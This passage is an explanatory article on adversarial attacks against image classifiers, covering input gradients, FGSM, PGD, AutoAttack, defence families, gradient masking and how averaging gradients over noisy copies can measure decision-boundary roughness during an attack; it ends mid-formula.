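# Gradient smoothing as a measure of decision-boundary complexity in defended and undefended image classifiers

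## What are input gradients, decision boundaries and defended classifiers?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern ones are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set during training. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Much work has since gone into building classifiers that resist such changes, and nearly as much into checking whether they do. One proposed way to check is to examine the classifier's gradients, which describe how its output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and measure how much they vary between nearby images.

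### Scores, margins and the boundary

For an image $x$ the network computes one number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the label is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training then tries to lower the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where $y$ is the true class. The loss is close to zero when the true class has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls.

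The score margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, $m(x) = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$. It is positive when the predicted label is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, so the margin reaches zero exactly where an image crosses out of its true class. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, so the boundary is a surface in a 3,072-dimensional space and can't be drawn.

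The input gradient is easy to compute. It is the vector of derivatives of a loss or score with respect to the pixel values, with the network's weights held fixed. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, with the image held fixed.) The input gradient points in the direction in which the loss or score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

A two-class linear classifier shows how the gradient and the boundary fit together. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the margin is too: $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The gradient of the margin is $w$ at every image, the boundary is perfectly flat, and the distance from $x$ to the boundary is

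$$\text{distance} = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

For a two-pixel input with $w = (3, 4)$ and a margin of 2, the gradient has length 5 and the boundary is $2/5 = 0.4$ away. Multiplying both logits by ten raises the margin to 20 and the gradient length to 50, but the boundary is still 0.4 away, so the margin alone does not determine the distance.

In a deep network the same formula gives only a first estimate, because the gradient changes as the input moves (the rate of that change is the curvature). If the gradient hardly changes between the image and the boundary, the estimate is good and that stretch of boundary is close to flat, but if it changes a lot, the estimate can be badly wrong. Erratic gradients may therefore be a sign of boundary complexity, meaning how bent, folded or fragmented the boundary is. Boundary complexity has several definitions, which can disagree.

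### Small changes and the attacks that find them

An attack may change the image only within a set limit. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value. The usual cap for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, usually at 0.5. This ℓ2 limit is considerably stricter, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ limit allows, makes a change of length 1.74.

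*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score to show why such small changes matter. If an attacker moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, all the changes push the score the same way, and the total shift is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is about 96 times the average absolute weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are all equal in size, random changes typically shift the score by less than twice that size. An attacker therefore needs to know which way to move each pixel value, and can get this from the gradient.

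The attack that follows from this is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM is exact, since no other change within the ℓ∞ limit increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error on these nearly black-and-white images to 99%.

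For a neural network one gradient is only a guess about what lies further off. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

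Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ attack iterations and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. A run of PGD produces an adversarial image and a sequence of gradients, one per iteration, which can also be studied.

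Attacks that take many steps can reduce accuracy far more than attacks that take one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports results for an ordinary ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with 97.5% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 43% under FGSM, a one-step attack, at 8/255, and to zero under PGD, which takes many steps. An undefended network can also fail at perturbations much smaller than 8/255. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues used an improved PGD to attack another ResNet-18, which had 94.36% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 49.09% at 1/255, 4.86% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

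### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. It is an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness within that limit, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that a better one could find. A weak attack can therefore make the classifier look more robust than it is.

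Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. The conjecture proved unreliable as a rule for testing defences. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a typical gap, with one training method scoring 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that has become the usual test.

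AutoAttack comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, who traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size. The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

When $p_y$ is very close to 1, every term nearly vanishes and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, and it changes no label and moves no boundary. Croce and Hein therefore built Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls, and gave it a second loss that such rescaling cannot affect:

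$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is just the score margin.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a version of the DLR loss aimed at particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that switches the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published non-random models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* adopted AutoAttack because it needs no tuning for each new defence. *RobustBench* also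 invites attacks tailored to particular defences, so that new defences are not fitted to one fixed test.

### The families of defence

An undefended classifier is trained only for accuracy on ordinary images. A defended classifier has been trained, altered or combined with preprocessing to resist adversarial perturbations.

Adversarial training is the most successful approach. An attack, usually PGD, generates perturbed images throughout training, and the network learns from those. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum,

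$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

with $\theta$ for the weights and $\delta$ for any change within the limit. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of about 46%, which was remarkable in 2017. AutoAttack later put their model at 44.04%, a small loss by the standards of the time.

A second family of defenses adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the length of the input gradient, or with the size of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel. The penalty is used because, by the distance formula, a shorter gradient puts the boundary further away for the same margin. The first family has a related effect in the linear case, where Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on worst-case images amounts to subtracting $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ from the margin. This also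 penalizes large gradients, although the effect fades once the margins are large.

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and alter the image before it is classified. Simple versions remove noise or compress the image. Purification methods reconstruct it to try to remove the adversarial perturbation. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack that is generally comparable to that of the best methods that use no extra training data.

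Randomised networks randomly alter either the image or the network itself on each run, so the same image gives a different gradient each time. Attackers respond by averaging gradients over many runs. In seven of nine evaluations of randomised defences, Croce and Hein lowered robust accuracy to more than ten percentage points below the reported figure.

Several of these defences score well because of gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients fail to point to adversarial examples that exist. A masked classifier can look robust under FGSM or PGD and then fail against an attack that doesn't rely on those gradients for its direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Mądry's form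 of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking.

### Where robust accuracy stands

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the AutoAttack figures for all 186 adversarially trained models on the *RobustBench* leaderboard. CIFAR-100 is a hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes.

| Test images and limit | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Mean robust accuracy, all listed models |
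|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

The newest model on that list dates from 2024, but measurements from 2026 fall in the same range. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested a WideResNet-70-16, a very large network for CIFAR-10, which scored 93.26% on clean images and about 70.7% under attack at 8/255. Small networks do much worse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training.

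Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of clean images right, about six points more than the most robust one. Robust accuracy probably can't reach 100% at this limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts a plateau near 90%. People also score about 90% on AutoAttack's images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label.

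MeanSparse, an addition to an adversarially trained network, holds all four records in the table. It replaces internal values that are close to their average with the average itself, so small changes there have no effect and the derivative is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks the gradient, which makes the defence harder to judge by its gradients. Most of the gain in robustness still seems to be real. On a ResNet-18, they found that MeanSparse raised accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%, and under a PGD attack redesigned with the defence in mind from 51.56% to 53.56%. In tests by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, two existing versions of Auto-PGD together lowered the CIFAR-100 record only slightly, to 44.31%.

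Steady gradients are no simpler to interpret. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s had the same gradient direction everywhere and a flat boundary, yet FGSM defeated it almost completely. Mądry and colleagues suggested that a robust boundary may even have to be "significantly more complicated" than one that merely separates clean images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) followed PGD step by step through small networks trained on pictures of clothing, and found similar agreement between successive gradients in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. Still, the distance formula relates gradient, margin and boundary, at least where the gradient is steady. Can the behaviour of gradients near an image reveal the shape of the boundary there, and how effective a defence is?

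## What does averaging a gradient over nearby inputs measure?

A single input gradient describes the loss at one image and, strictly speaking, nowhere else. The obvious way to find out whether it also holds nearby is to add a little random noise to the image, compute the gradient again, and repeat this several times. The average of the results is the smoothed gradient:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x+\xi_i,\, y), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

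Here $m$ is the number of noisy copies, and each $\xi_i$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. The noise scale $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of this noise and is the same for every pixel value. The network's weights and the label $y$ stay fixed.

### The gradient of a blurred loss

Averaging the loss over noisy copies of each image gives a smoothed loss, $L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[L(x+\xi, y)]$. This blurs the loss across the space of all possible images, much as an out-of-focus lens blurs a picture. The operation is called the Weierstrass transform, and its textbook version has one variable and a fixed amount of blur. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) extended it to many variables and an adjustable amount of blur, $\sigma$, to test defences.

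The gradient of the blurred loss is easy to find. A small step in $x$ moves every noisy copy by the same step, so the change in the average is the average of the changes:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[L(x+\xi, y)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla L(x+\xi, y)].$$

The smoothed gradient $G$ estimates the right-hand side, and therefore the gradient of the blurred loss, from $m$ samples. This avoids computing the blurred loss itself, which would require integrating over 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image.

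The identity requires a loss without jumps. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. These units put kinks in the loss, but the identity still holds. A staircase shows why jumps are a problem. It is flat everywhere except at the steps, so averaging its slope over nearby points gives zero, but blurring the staircase gives a ramp, whose slope is not zero. The same thing can happen with a defence that rounds pixel values.

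Averaging also makes any classifier look smoother. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved that if a model's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, its smoothed gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. This limit holds however jagged the original function is. For a class probability, $F$ is 1, so the limit is 50 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and 5,000 at $\sigma = 0.02$. The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. When a smoothed gradient barely changes from one image to the next, the reason may be the choice of $\sigma$ more than the classifier.

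### A loss with ripples

A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Take

$$L(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x),$$

a steady climb with small ripples on it, one every 0.126. The ripples change the loss by only 0.1, but they dominate its slope, $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, which swings between −4 and 6. An attacker who wants to raise the loss and starts at an unlucky point would read off a slope of −4 and walk the wrong way.

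Averaging over Gaussian noise leaves the climb alone and shrinks the ripples by a fixed factor:

$$L_\sigma'(x) = 1 + 5\,e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}\cos(50x).$$

At $\sigma = 0.004$ the factor is 0.98, so the blur barely changes the slope. At $\sigma = 0.02$ the factor is 0.61, so the swing of ±5 shrinks to about ±3 and the slope ranges from about −2 to 4. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the factor is about four millionths, so the slope is effectively 1 everywhere.

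So at $\sigma = 0.1$ the rippled loss has the same smoothed gradient as the straight line $L(x) = x$. Someone who looked only at $G$ would conclude that both functions are perfectly smooth. The roughness shows up in the difference between the raw and smoothed gradients, which is zero on the straight line and up to 5 on the rippled loss.

The noise scale $\sigma$ determines which ripples in the gradient this comparison detects. A Gaussian blur halves the amplitude of a ripple whose wavelength is about $5.3\sigma$. Much shorter ripples vanish from $G$ and appear as a difference between the raw and smoothed gradients, while much longer ones remain in both and cause almost no difference. A classifier's gradient can therefore be rough at one noise scale and smooth at another, so a claim that it is smooth is incomplete without a value of $\sigma$.

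An average over a finite number of copies, $m$, only approximates the exact average described above. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an average of ten copies would have a mean of 1 and a standard error of about 1.1, and nearly one time in five it would have the wrong sign. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $m$, so reducing it to 0.11 would take 1,000 copies.

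### From shattered gradients to smoothed ones

The first evidence that real networks have ripples like these came from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017). The paper investigated why very deep networks train so much better with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The researchers built toy networks that turn one number into another, with 200 neurons per layer and random weights, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the slope at one input didn't help predict the slope at the next. The researchers called such gradients shattered.

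They also proved that in a plain network with $L$ layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs decays as $1/2^L$, which is about one in 17 million for 24 layers. Skip connections alone slow the decay to $(3/4)^L$. Adding batch normalisation, a rescaling step that most image classifiers include, slows it further to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$.

These results don't apply directly to a trained classifier because they describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen during training. The results also concern "typical" pairs of inputs, for which only a quarter of the neurons in each layer are active for both inputs. Two slightly noisy copies of one photograph probably share many more active neurons.

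In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) looked at trained networks for a different reason. They were working on saliency maps, which display the input gradient as a picture to show which pixels influenced a decision. They suspected that these maps tend to look speckled because the derivative "may fluctuate sharply at small scales". To illustrate this, they moved a photograph in tiny steps towards a noisy copy ($\sigma = 0.01$) that no person could tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies, which is the formula for $G$ with a class score in place of the loss.

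The averaged maps looked cleaner, but Smilkov and colleagues had to judge them by eye because nobody knows what a correct map looks like. They left open other explanations, such as noise affecting some textures more than others, and they weren't trying to measure roughness.

Stronger evidence that the fine detail is mostly useless came from attacks. An attacker who can't see inside a target network may craft adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used a smoothed gradient for such attacks, an idea they credited to both earlier papers. They split the raw gradient $g$ into a part along the smoothed gradient $G$ and a remainder $h$ perpendicular to it, then plotted how two networks classified an image as they moved it along each direction.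 On the network that had supplied the gradient, a small step along either direction changed the label. On the second network, a small step along $G$ still changed the label but even a large step along $h$ did not, so $h$ seems to be largely specific to the first network.

Replacing $g$ with $G$ in the attack made it transfer better between networks. On ImageNet, attacks crafted on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-152 50.1% of the time with raw gradients and 80.6% with smoothed ones, using 100 gradient computations per image in both cases. All these networks were undefended, so a rough loss alone doesn't show that a classifier has a defence. Wu and colleagues suggested that ordinary training produces some gradient masking.

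Later work used the smoothed gradient to compare defended and undefended classifiers. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, used it as the horizontal axis in plots of the decision boundary before and after their defence. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, computed it at successive PGD iterations for several defences.

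### How closely the gradients agree

A single number for how much the raw gradients differ in direction makes classifiers easier to compare. The length of $G$ partly reflects this difference, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. But it also depends on the raw gradients' lengths, which rescaling the logits can change without moving the boundary. Copies that the network classifies correctly with near certainty also contribute little to the average, because their cross-entropy gradients nearly vanish.

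The fix is to divide each gradient by its own length first. With $u_i = g_i / \lVert g_i \rVert_2$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at the $i$-th copy, the mean resultant length is

$$R = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \Big\rVert_2 .$$

It is 1 if all the gradients have the same direction and falls towards 0 as they cancel. (The order of operations matters. Averaging first and then dividing $G$ by its own length always gives a vector of length 1, and the information about agreement is gone.)

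Squaring $R$ shows what it depends on. The square is a sum over all pairs of unit gradients, divided by $m^2$. Each of the $m$ gradients paired with itself contributes 1. The other $m(m-1)$ pairs contribute the cosines of the angles between them. If $c$ is the average of those cosines, then

$$R^2 = \frac{m + m(m-1)c}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)c .$$

The $1/m$ term makes $R$ depend on the number of copies as well as on how well the gradients agree. With ten copies, unrelated gradients ($c = 0$) still give $R = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. This value drops to 0.14 with 50 copies and 0.03 with 1,000. The number of copies matters less as agreement rises, so $c = 0.5$ gives 0.74 with ten copies and 0.71 with 1,000. An $R$ of 0.32 therefore indicates no agreement if a study used ten copies, but $c \approx 0.10$ if it used 1,000.

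Solving for $c$ removes the problem:

$$c = \frac{mR^2 - 1}{m - 1}.$$

The corrected value no longer depends systematically on $m$, so it can be compared between studies that used different numbers of copies but the same $\sigma$. It can fall slightly below zero by chance. Chance has little effect in 3,072 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.02. An average cosine of 0.10 therefore indicates a real common direction, even though gradients with that cosine are 84 degrees apart, and averaging the gradients over enough copies will reveal it.

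On the rippled loss, a gradient can only point up or down. At a point where the slope is −4, about 83% of the noisy copies also have a negative slope when $\sigma = 0.02$, so $R$ is about 0.66 for large $m$. The copies agree fairly well, although most of their gradients point against the loss's overall upward trend. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the copies spread over several ripples, 56% of the slopes are positive and 44% negative, and $R$ is only 0.13. The larger $\sigma$ makes $G$ steadier from place to place but reduces the agreement between copies. These two properties are easy to confuse because "smoother gradients" could describe either a steadier $G$ or closer agreement.

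### How far away the copies are

A noise scale of 0.02 sounds tiny. On pixel values between 0 and 1 it amounts to about five of the 255 brightness steps. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the changes add up to a Euclidean distance of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{3072} = 0.02 \times 55.4 \approx 1.1 .$$

Because so many values vary independently, nearly all the copies lie in a thin shell of radius 1.1 around the image. That radius is more than twice the usual ℓ2 attack limit of 0.5, but less than the distance of 1.74 from the image to a corner of the cube that the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. The copies still fall outside that cube, because about 12% of their individual values move by more than 8/255.

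Along any single direction chosen in advance, including the direction of the gradient, the noisy copies stay very close to the original image, because the noise has a standard deviation of just 0.02. Their overall distance of 1.1 comes from thousands of small, unrelated shifts. An attack concentrates its whole perturbation in one harmful direction, so it can easily cross a boundary that none of the copies come near. High agreement among the copies is therefore weak evidence about the boundaries an attack can reach further out.

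Some of the noise also pushes pixel values outside the valid range. For example, half of all noise draws would make a black pixel darker than black. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at SmoothGrad's usual setting, a $\sigma$ of 20% of the pixel range. The noise pushed some values out of range in every photograph, and 12.6% of values overall. They proposed giving each pixel its own $\sigma$, smaller for pixels that are already near black or white. This cleans up saliency maps, but the smoothing then differs between images, which makes their readings harder to compare.

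Researchers have settled on very different values of $\sigma$ and $m$:

| Work | Use of the smoothed gradient | σ, pixel range 0 to 1 | m | Distance moved by a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues | Saliency maps | 0.1 to 0.2 | 50 | 5.5 to 11.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Transferable attacks | 0.059 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Eustratiadis and colleagues | Attacks on defences | 0.05 | 16 | 2.8 |
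| Yue and colleagues | Comparing defences under PGD | 0.02 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Plots of the boundary | 0.004 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The last column makes the noise scales comparable, though several of these studies used other images. For example, Yue and colleagues used greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, which have 1,024 values, so their copies moved by about 0.64. Eustratiadis and colleagues give their $\sigma$ for normalised images, which may not run from 0 to 1, so their distance is approximate.

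The largest $\sigma$ in the table is about fifty times the smallest. On the rippled loss, the bottom row's setting would leave the ripples almost untouched, while the top row's would erase them. The values differ partly because the researchers had different goals. Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise that gave the clearest pictures, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, looked for the highest attack success. They found that the gain levelled off after about 30 copies and the best $\sigma$ was around 15 brightness steps. A much smaller $\sigma$ failed to smooth the loss, and a much larger one made $G$ a poor estimate of the slope at the image itself. Eustratiadis and colleagues also found that the best value was in the middle of the range.

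A setting that produces good pictures or strong attacks may not be suitable for measuring roughness. In the 2018 experiments, the best $\sigma$ also depended on the network: about 15 steps for a ResNet-18 and 20 for a DenseNet-161. If networks are rough at different scales, a comparison at a single $\sigma$ may favour one by accident. Computing $c$ at several noise scales is a safer way to judge whether one classifier is smoother than another.

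### Three other kinds of averaging

Papers on attacks and defences average gradients in other ways too, and often call the result "smoothed" as well.

One is averaging over a defence's own randomness. Attackers of randomised networks average the gradient over $n$ runs on the same image, a method known as expectation over transformation, or EOT. It gives a better estimate of the gradient at $x$ but, as Eustratiadis and colleagues point out, it carries no information about the gradient anywhere else. On a network without randomness it does nothing, since all $n$ gradients are the same. The distinction matters for $R$, because a randomised defence can have a low $R$ even if its average loss is perfectly smooth. A simple check is to compute $R$ with $\sigma = 0$. Any value below 1 then comes from the defence's own randomness, and the remedy is to average over many runs at each noisy copy before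 comparing the copies. (Randomised smoothing is different again: it is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.)

Momentum averages over attack iterations. At each step the attacker adds the newest gradient to a running total,

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\rVert_1},$$

and moves according to the sign of $v_{t+1}$. The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep. This also combines gradients from several inputs, but those inputs lie along the attack's own path, and each depends on the gradients before it. They aren't a random sample of the neighbourhood, so the total doesn't estimate the gradient of a blurred loss.

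In Wu and Zhu's tests, attacks crafted on a ResNet-18 fooled a DenseNet-121 65.6% of the time with momentum, 73.1% with smoothing and 86.5% with both. Smoothing had an advantage in this comparison because it used twenty gradients per step, while momentum used one. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) also combines the two ideas, using the variation of the gradient around a point to adjust an iterative attack.

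The last kind blurs a single gradient across pixels, replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. This is also a Gaussian convolution, but it runs over the width and height of one image and involves no other inputs. Suppose a linear classifier's weights alternate between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard. Its gradient is the same at every input, so averaging over noisy copies changes nothing and $R$ is exactly 1, but blurring across pixels removes the pattern almost completely. We therefore can't judge how much a gradient varies between nearby inputs by how noisy it looks.

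## How is a normalised smooth gradient computed across the steps of an attack?

An attack such as PGD produces a sequence of images, and researchers can compute the smoothed gradient $G$ at each one. Yue and colleagues did this while testing their own defence, the G-filter, and called the result the "normalized smooth gradient". The G-filter processes an image before it reaches the network. It simulates the electrical links between neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina, which smooth out noise.

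They attacked 1,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images with 30 iterations of PGD, using steps of 0.0012 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. At each iteration they averaged the cross-entropy gradient over ten noisy copies and divided the average by its own length:

$$\hat G = \frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_2}.$$

This gave 30,000 directions for each classifier. To plot them in three dimensions, Yue and colleagues used local linear embedding, which maps points into fewer dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. They then averaged the 1,000 mapped points at each iteration and joined the 30 averages into a path.

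They drew these paths for five versions of a ResNet-50. One was undefended, one was adversarially trained, and the other three preprocessed the image with JPEG compression, a reduction to 3 bits per pixel, or the G-filter. The G-filter model's path stayed in a small region, while the other four looked like straight lines. The G-filter model was also 47.5% accurate under PGD, compared with about 10% for the models with the other two kinds of preprocessing. Yue and colleagues concluded that the filter makes the best attack direction hard to find.

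The paths are weak evidence for this. Each point in the plot represents a gradient direction, so a short path could equally mean that the gradient hardly turned during the attack, which would make the attack easier. Or the gradients may have turned a lot, but differently for each image, and cancelled out in the average over 1,000 images. The paths' sizes are also hard to compare, because Yue and colleagues seem to have embedded each classifier's directions separately, which gives each plot its own axes and scale. A measure of smoothness should produce one number per image and iteration before any averaging over images.

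### The procedure

No standard statistic goes by this name, so the procedure below combines parts from several papers. The smoothed gradient at each attack iteration comes from Wu and colleagues, and the practice of keeping every image along the attack path from Durgule. For an image $x$ with true label $y$:

1. Run PGD for $T$ iterations and keep every image, $x^0, x^1, \dots, x^T$.
2. Make $m$ noisy copies of each one, $x^t + \xi_i$, with noise scale $\sigma$.
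3. Compute the input gradient at each copy, $g_i^t = \nabla_x L(x^t + \xi_i, y)$.
4. Average these to get $G^t$.
5. Normalise to get a single number. One option is the length ratio, $$q^t = \frac{\lVert G^t \rVert_2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert g_i^t \rVert_2}.$$
6. Repeat for $N$ images, then average the $N$ numbers at each iteration to get a curve.

The length ratio $q$ is 1 if all the gradients point the same way, and it equals the mean resultant length $R$ if they all have the same length. Otherwise $q$ and $R$ can differ a lot. Suppose one of ten copies has a gradient of length 10, the other nine have gradients of length 0.1, and all ten gradients are perpendicular to each other. Then $R$ is 0.32, the value for no agreement, but $q$ is 0.92 because the one long gradient dominates the average. But $q$ also gives little weight to copies with almost no gradient, whose directions may be mostly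 rounding error. It makes sense to report both $R$ and $q$.

The noisy copies should be allowed to exceed the attack limit. Late in an attack, many pixel values are at the limit, and clipping the copies would remove about half of the noise from those pixels. The effective noise scale would then shrink as the attack went on, which alone might make the gradients seem to become smoother.

This procedure uses the raw gradient to choose the attack's steps and the smoothed gradient only for measurement. Wu and colleagues' attack chooses its steps with the smoothed gradient, so $m$ and $\sigma$ affect the attack's path as well as the measurements taken along it. With Yue and colleagues' settings, the measurement takes 300,000 gradients per classifier, while the attack takes only 30,000.

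### Why gradient lengths need normalising

Rescaling the logits changes gradient lengths without moving the boundary, and during an attack the effect can be enormous. Take the earlier two-class linear classifier, with $\lVert w \rVert_2 = 5$ and a margin of 2, and multiply both logits by a constant $a$. If $m(x)$ is the original margin, the cross-entropy gradient has length

$$\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2 = \frac{a\lVert w \rVert_2}{1 + e^{a\,m(x)}}.$$

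This gradient length is 0.60 for $a = 1$ and about 0.0000001 for $a = 10$. If an attack then moves the image straight across the boundary, to the point where the original margin is −2, the length rises to 4.4 for $a = 1$ and to 50 for $a = 10$. The gradient length therefore grows about sevenfold during the attack for $a = 1$ and about 500-million-fold for $a = 10$, although both classifiers have the same flat boundary and neither gradient changes direction.

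A defender can deliberately rescale the logits by dividing them by a "temperature" far below 1 when the model is in use. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), this makes the model extremely confident and can disrupt an attacker's search. Training can also rescale the logits unintentionally. According to *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), they keep growing under cross-entropy training, so two copies of one network saved at different times may have very different gradient lengths.

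This makes the average length of the raw gradient hard to interpret. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* uses it as a possible sign of gradient masking, because a defence that has steep gradients and still stops one-step attacks probably has a curved loss surface. But larger logits can also lengthen the gradient, even when the surface isn't curved.

For two classes, dividing by length removes the scale completely. With more classes, rescaling the logits can also turn the cross-entropy gradient, which is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

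$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y).$$

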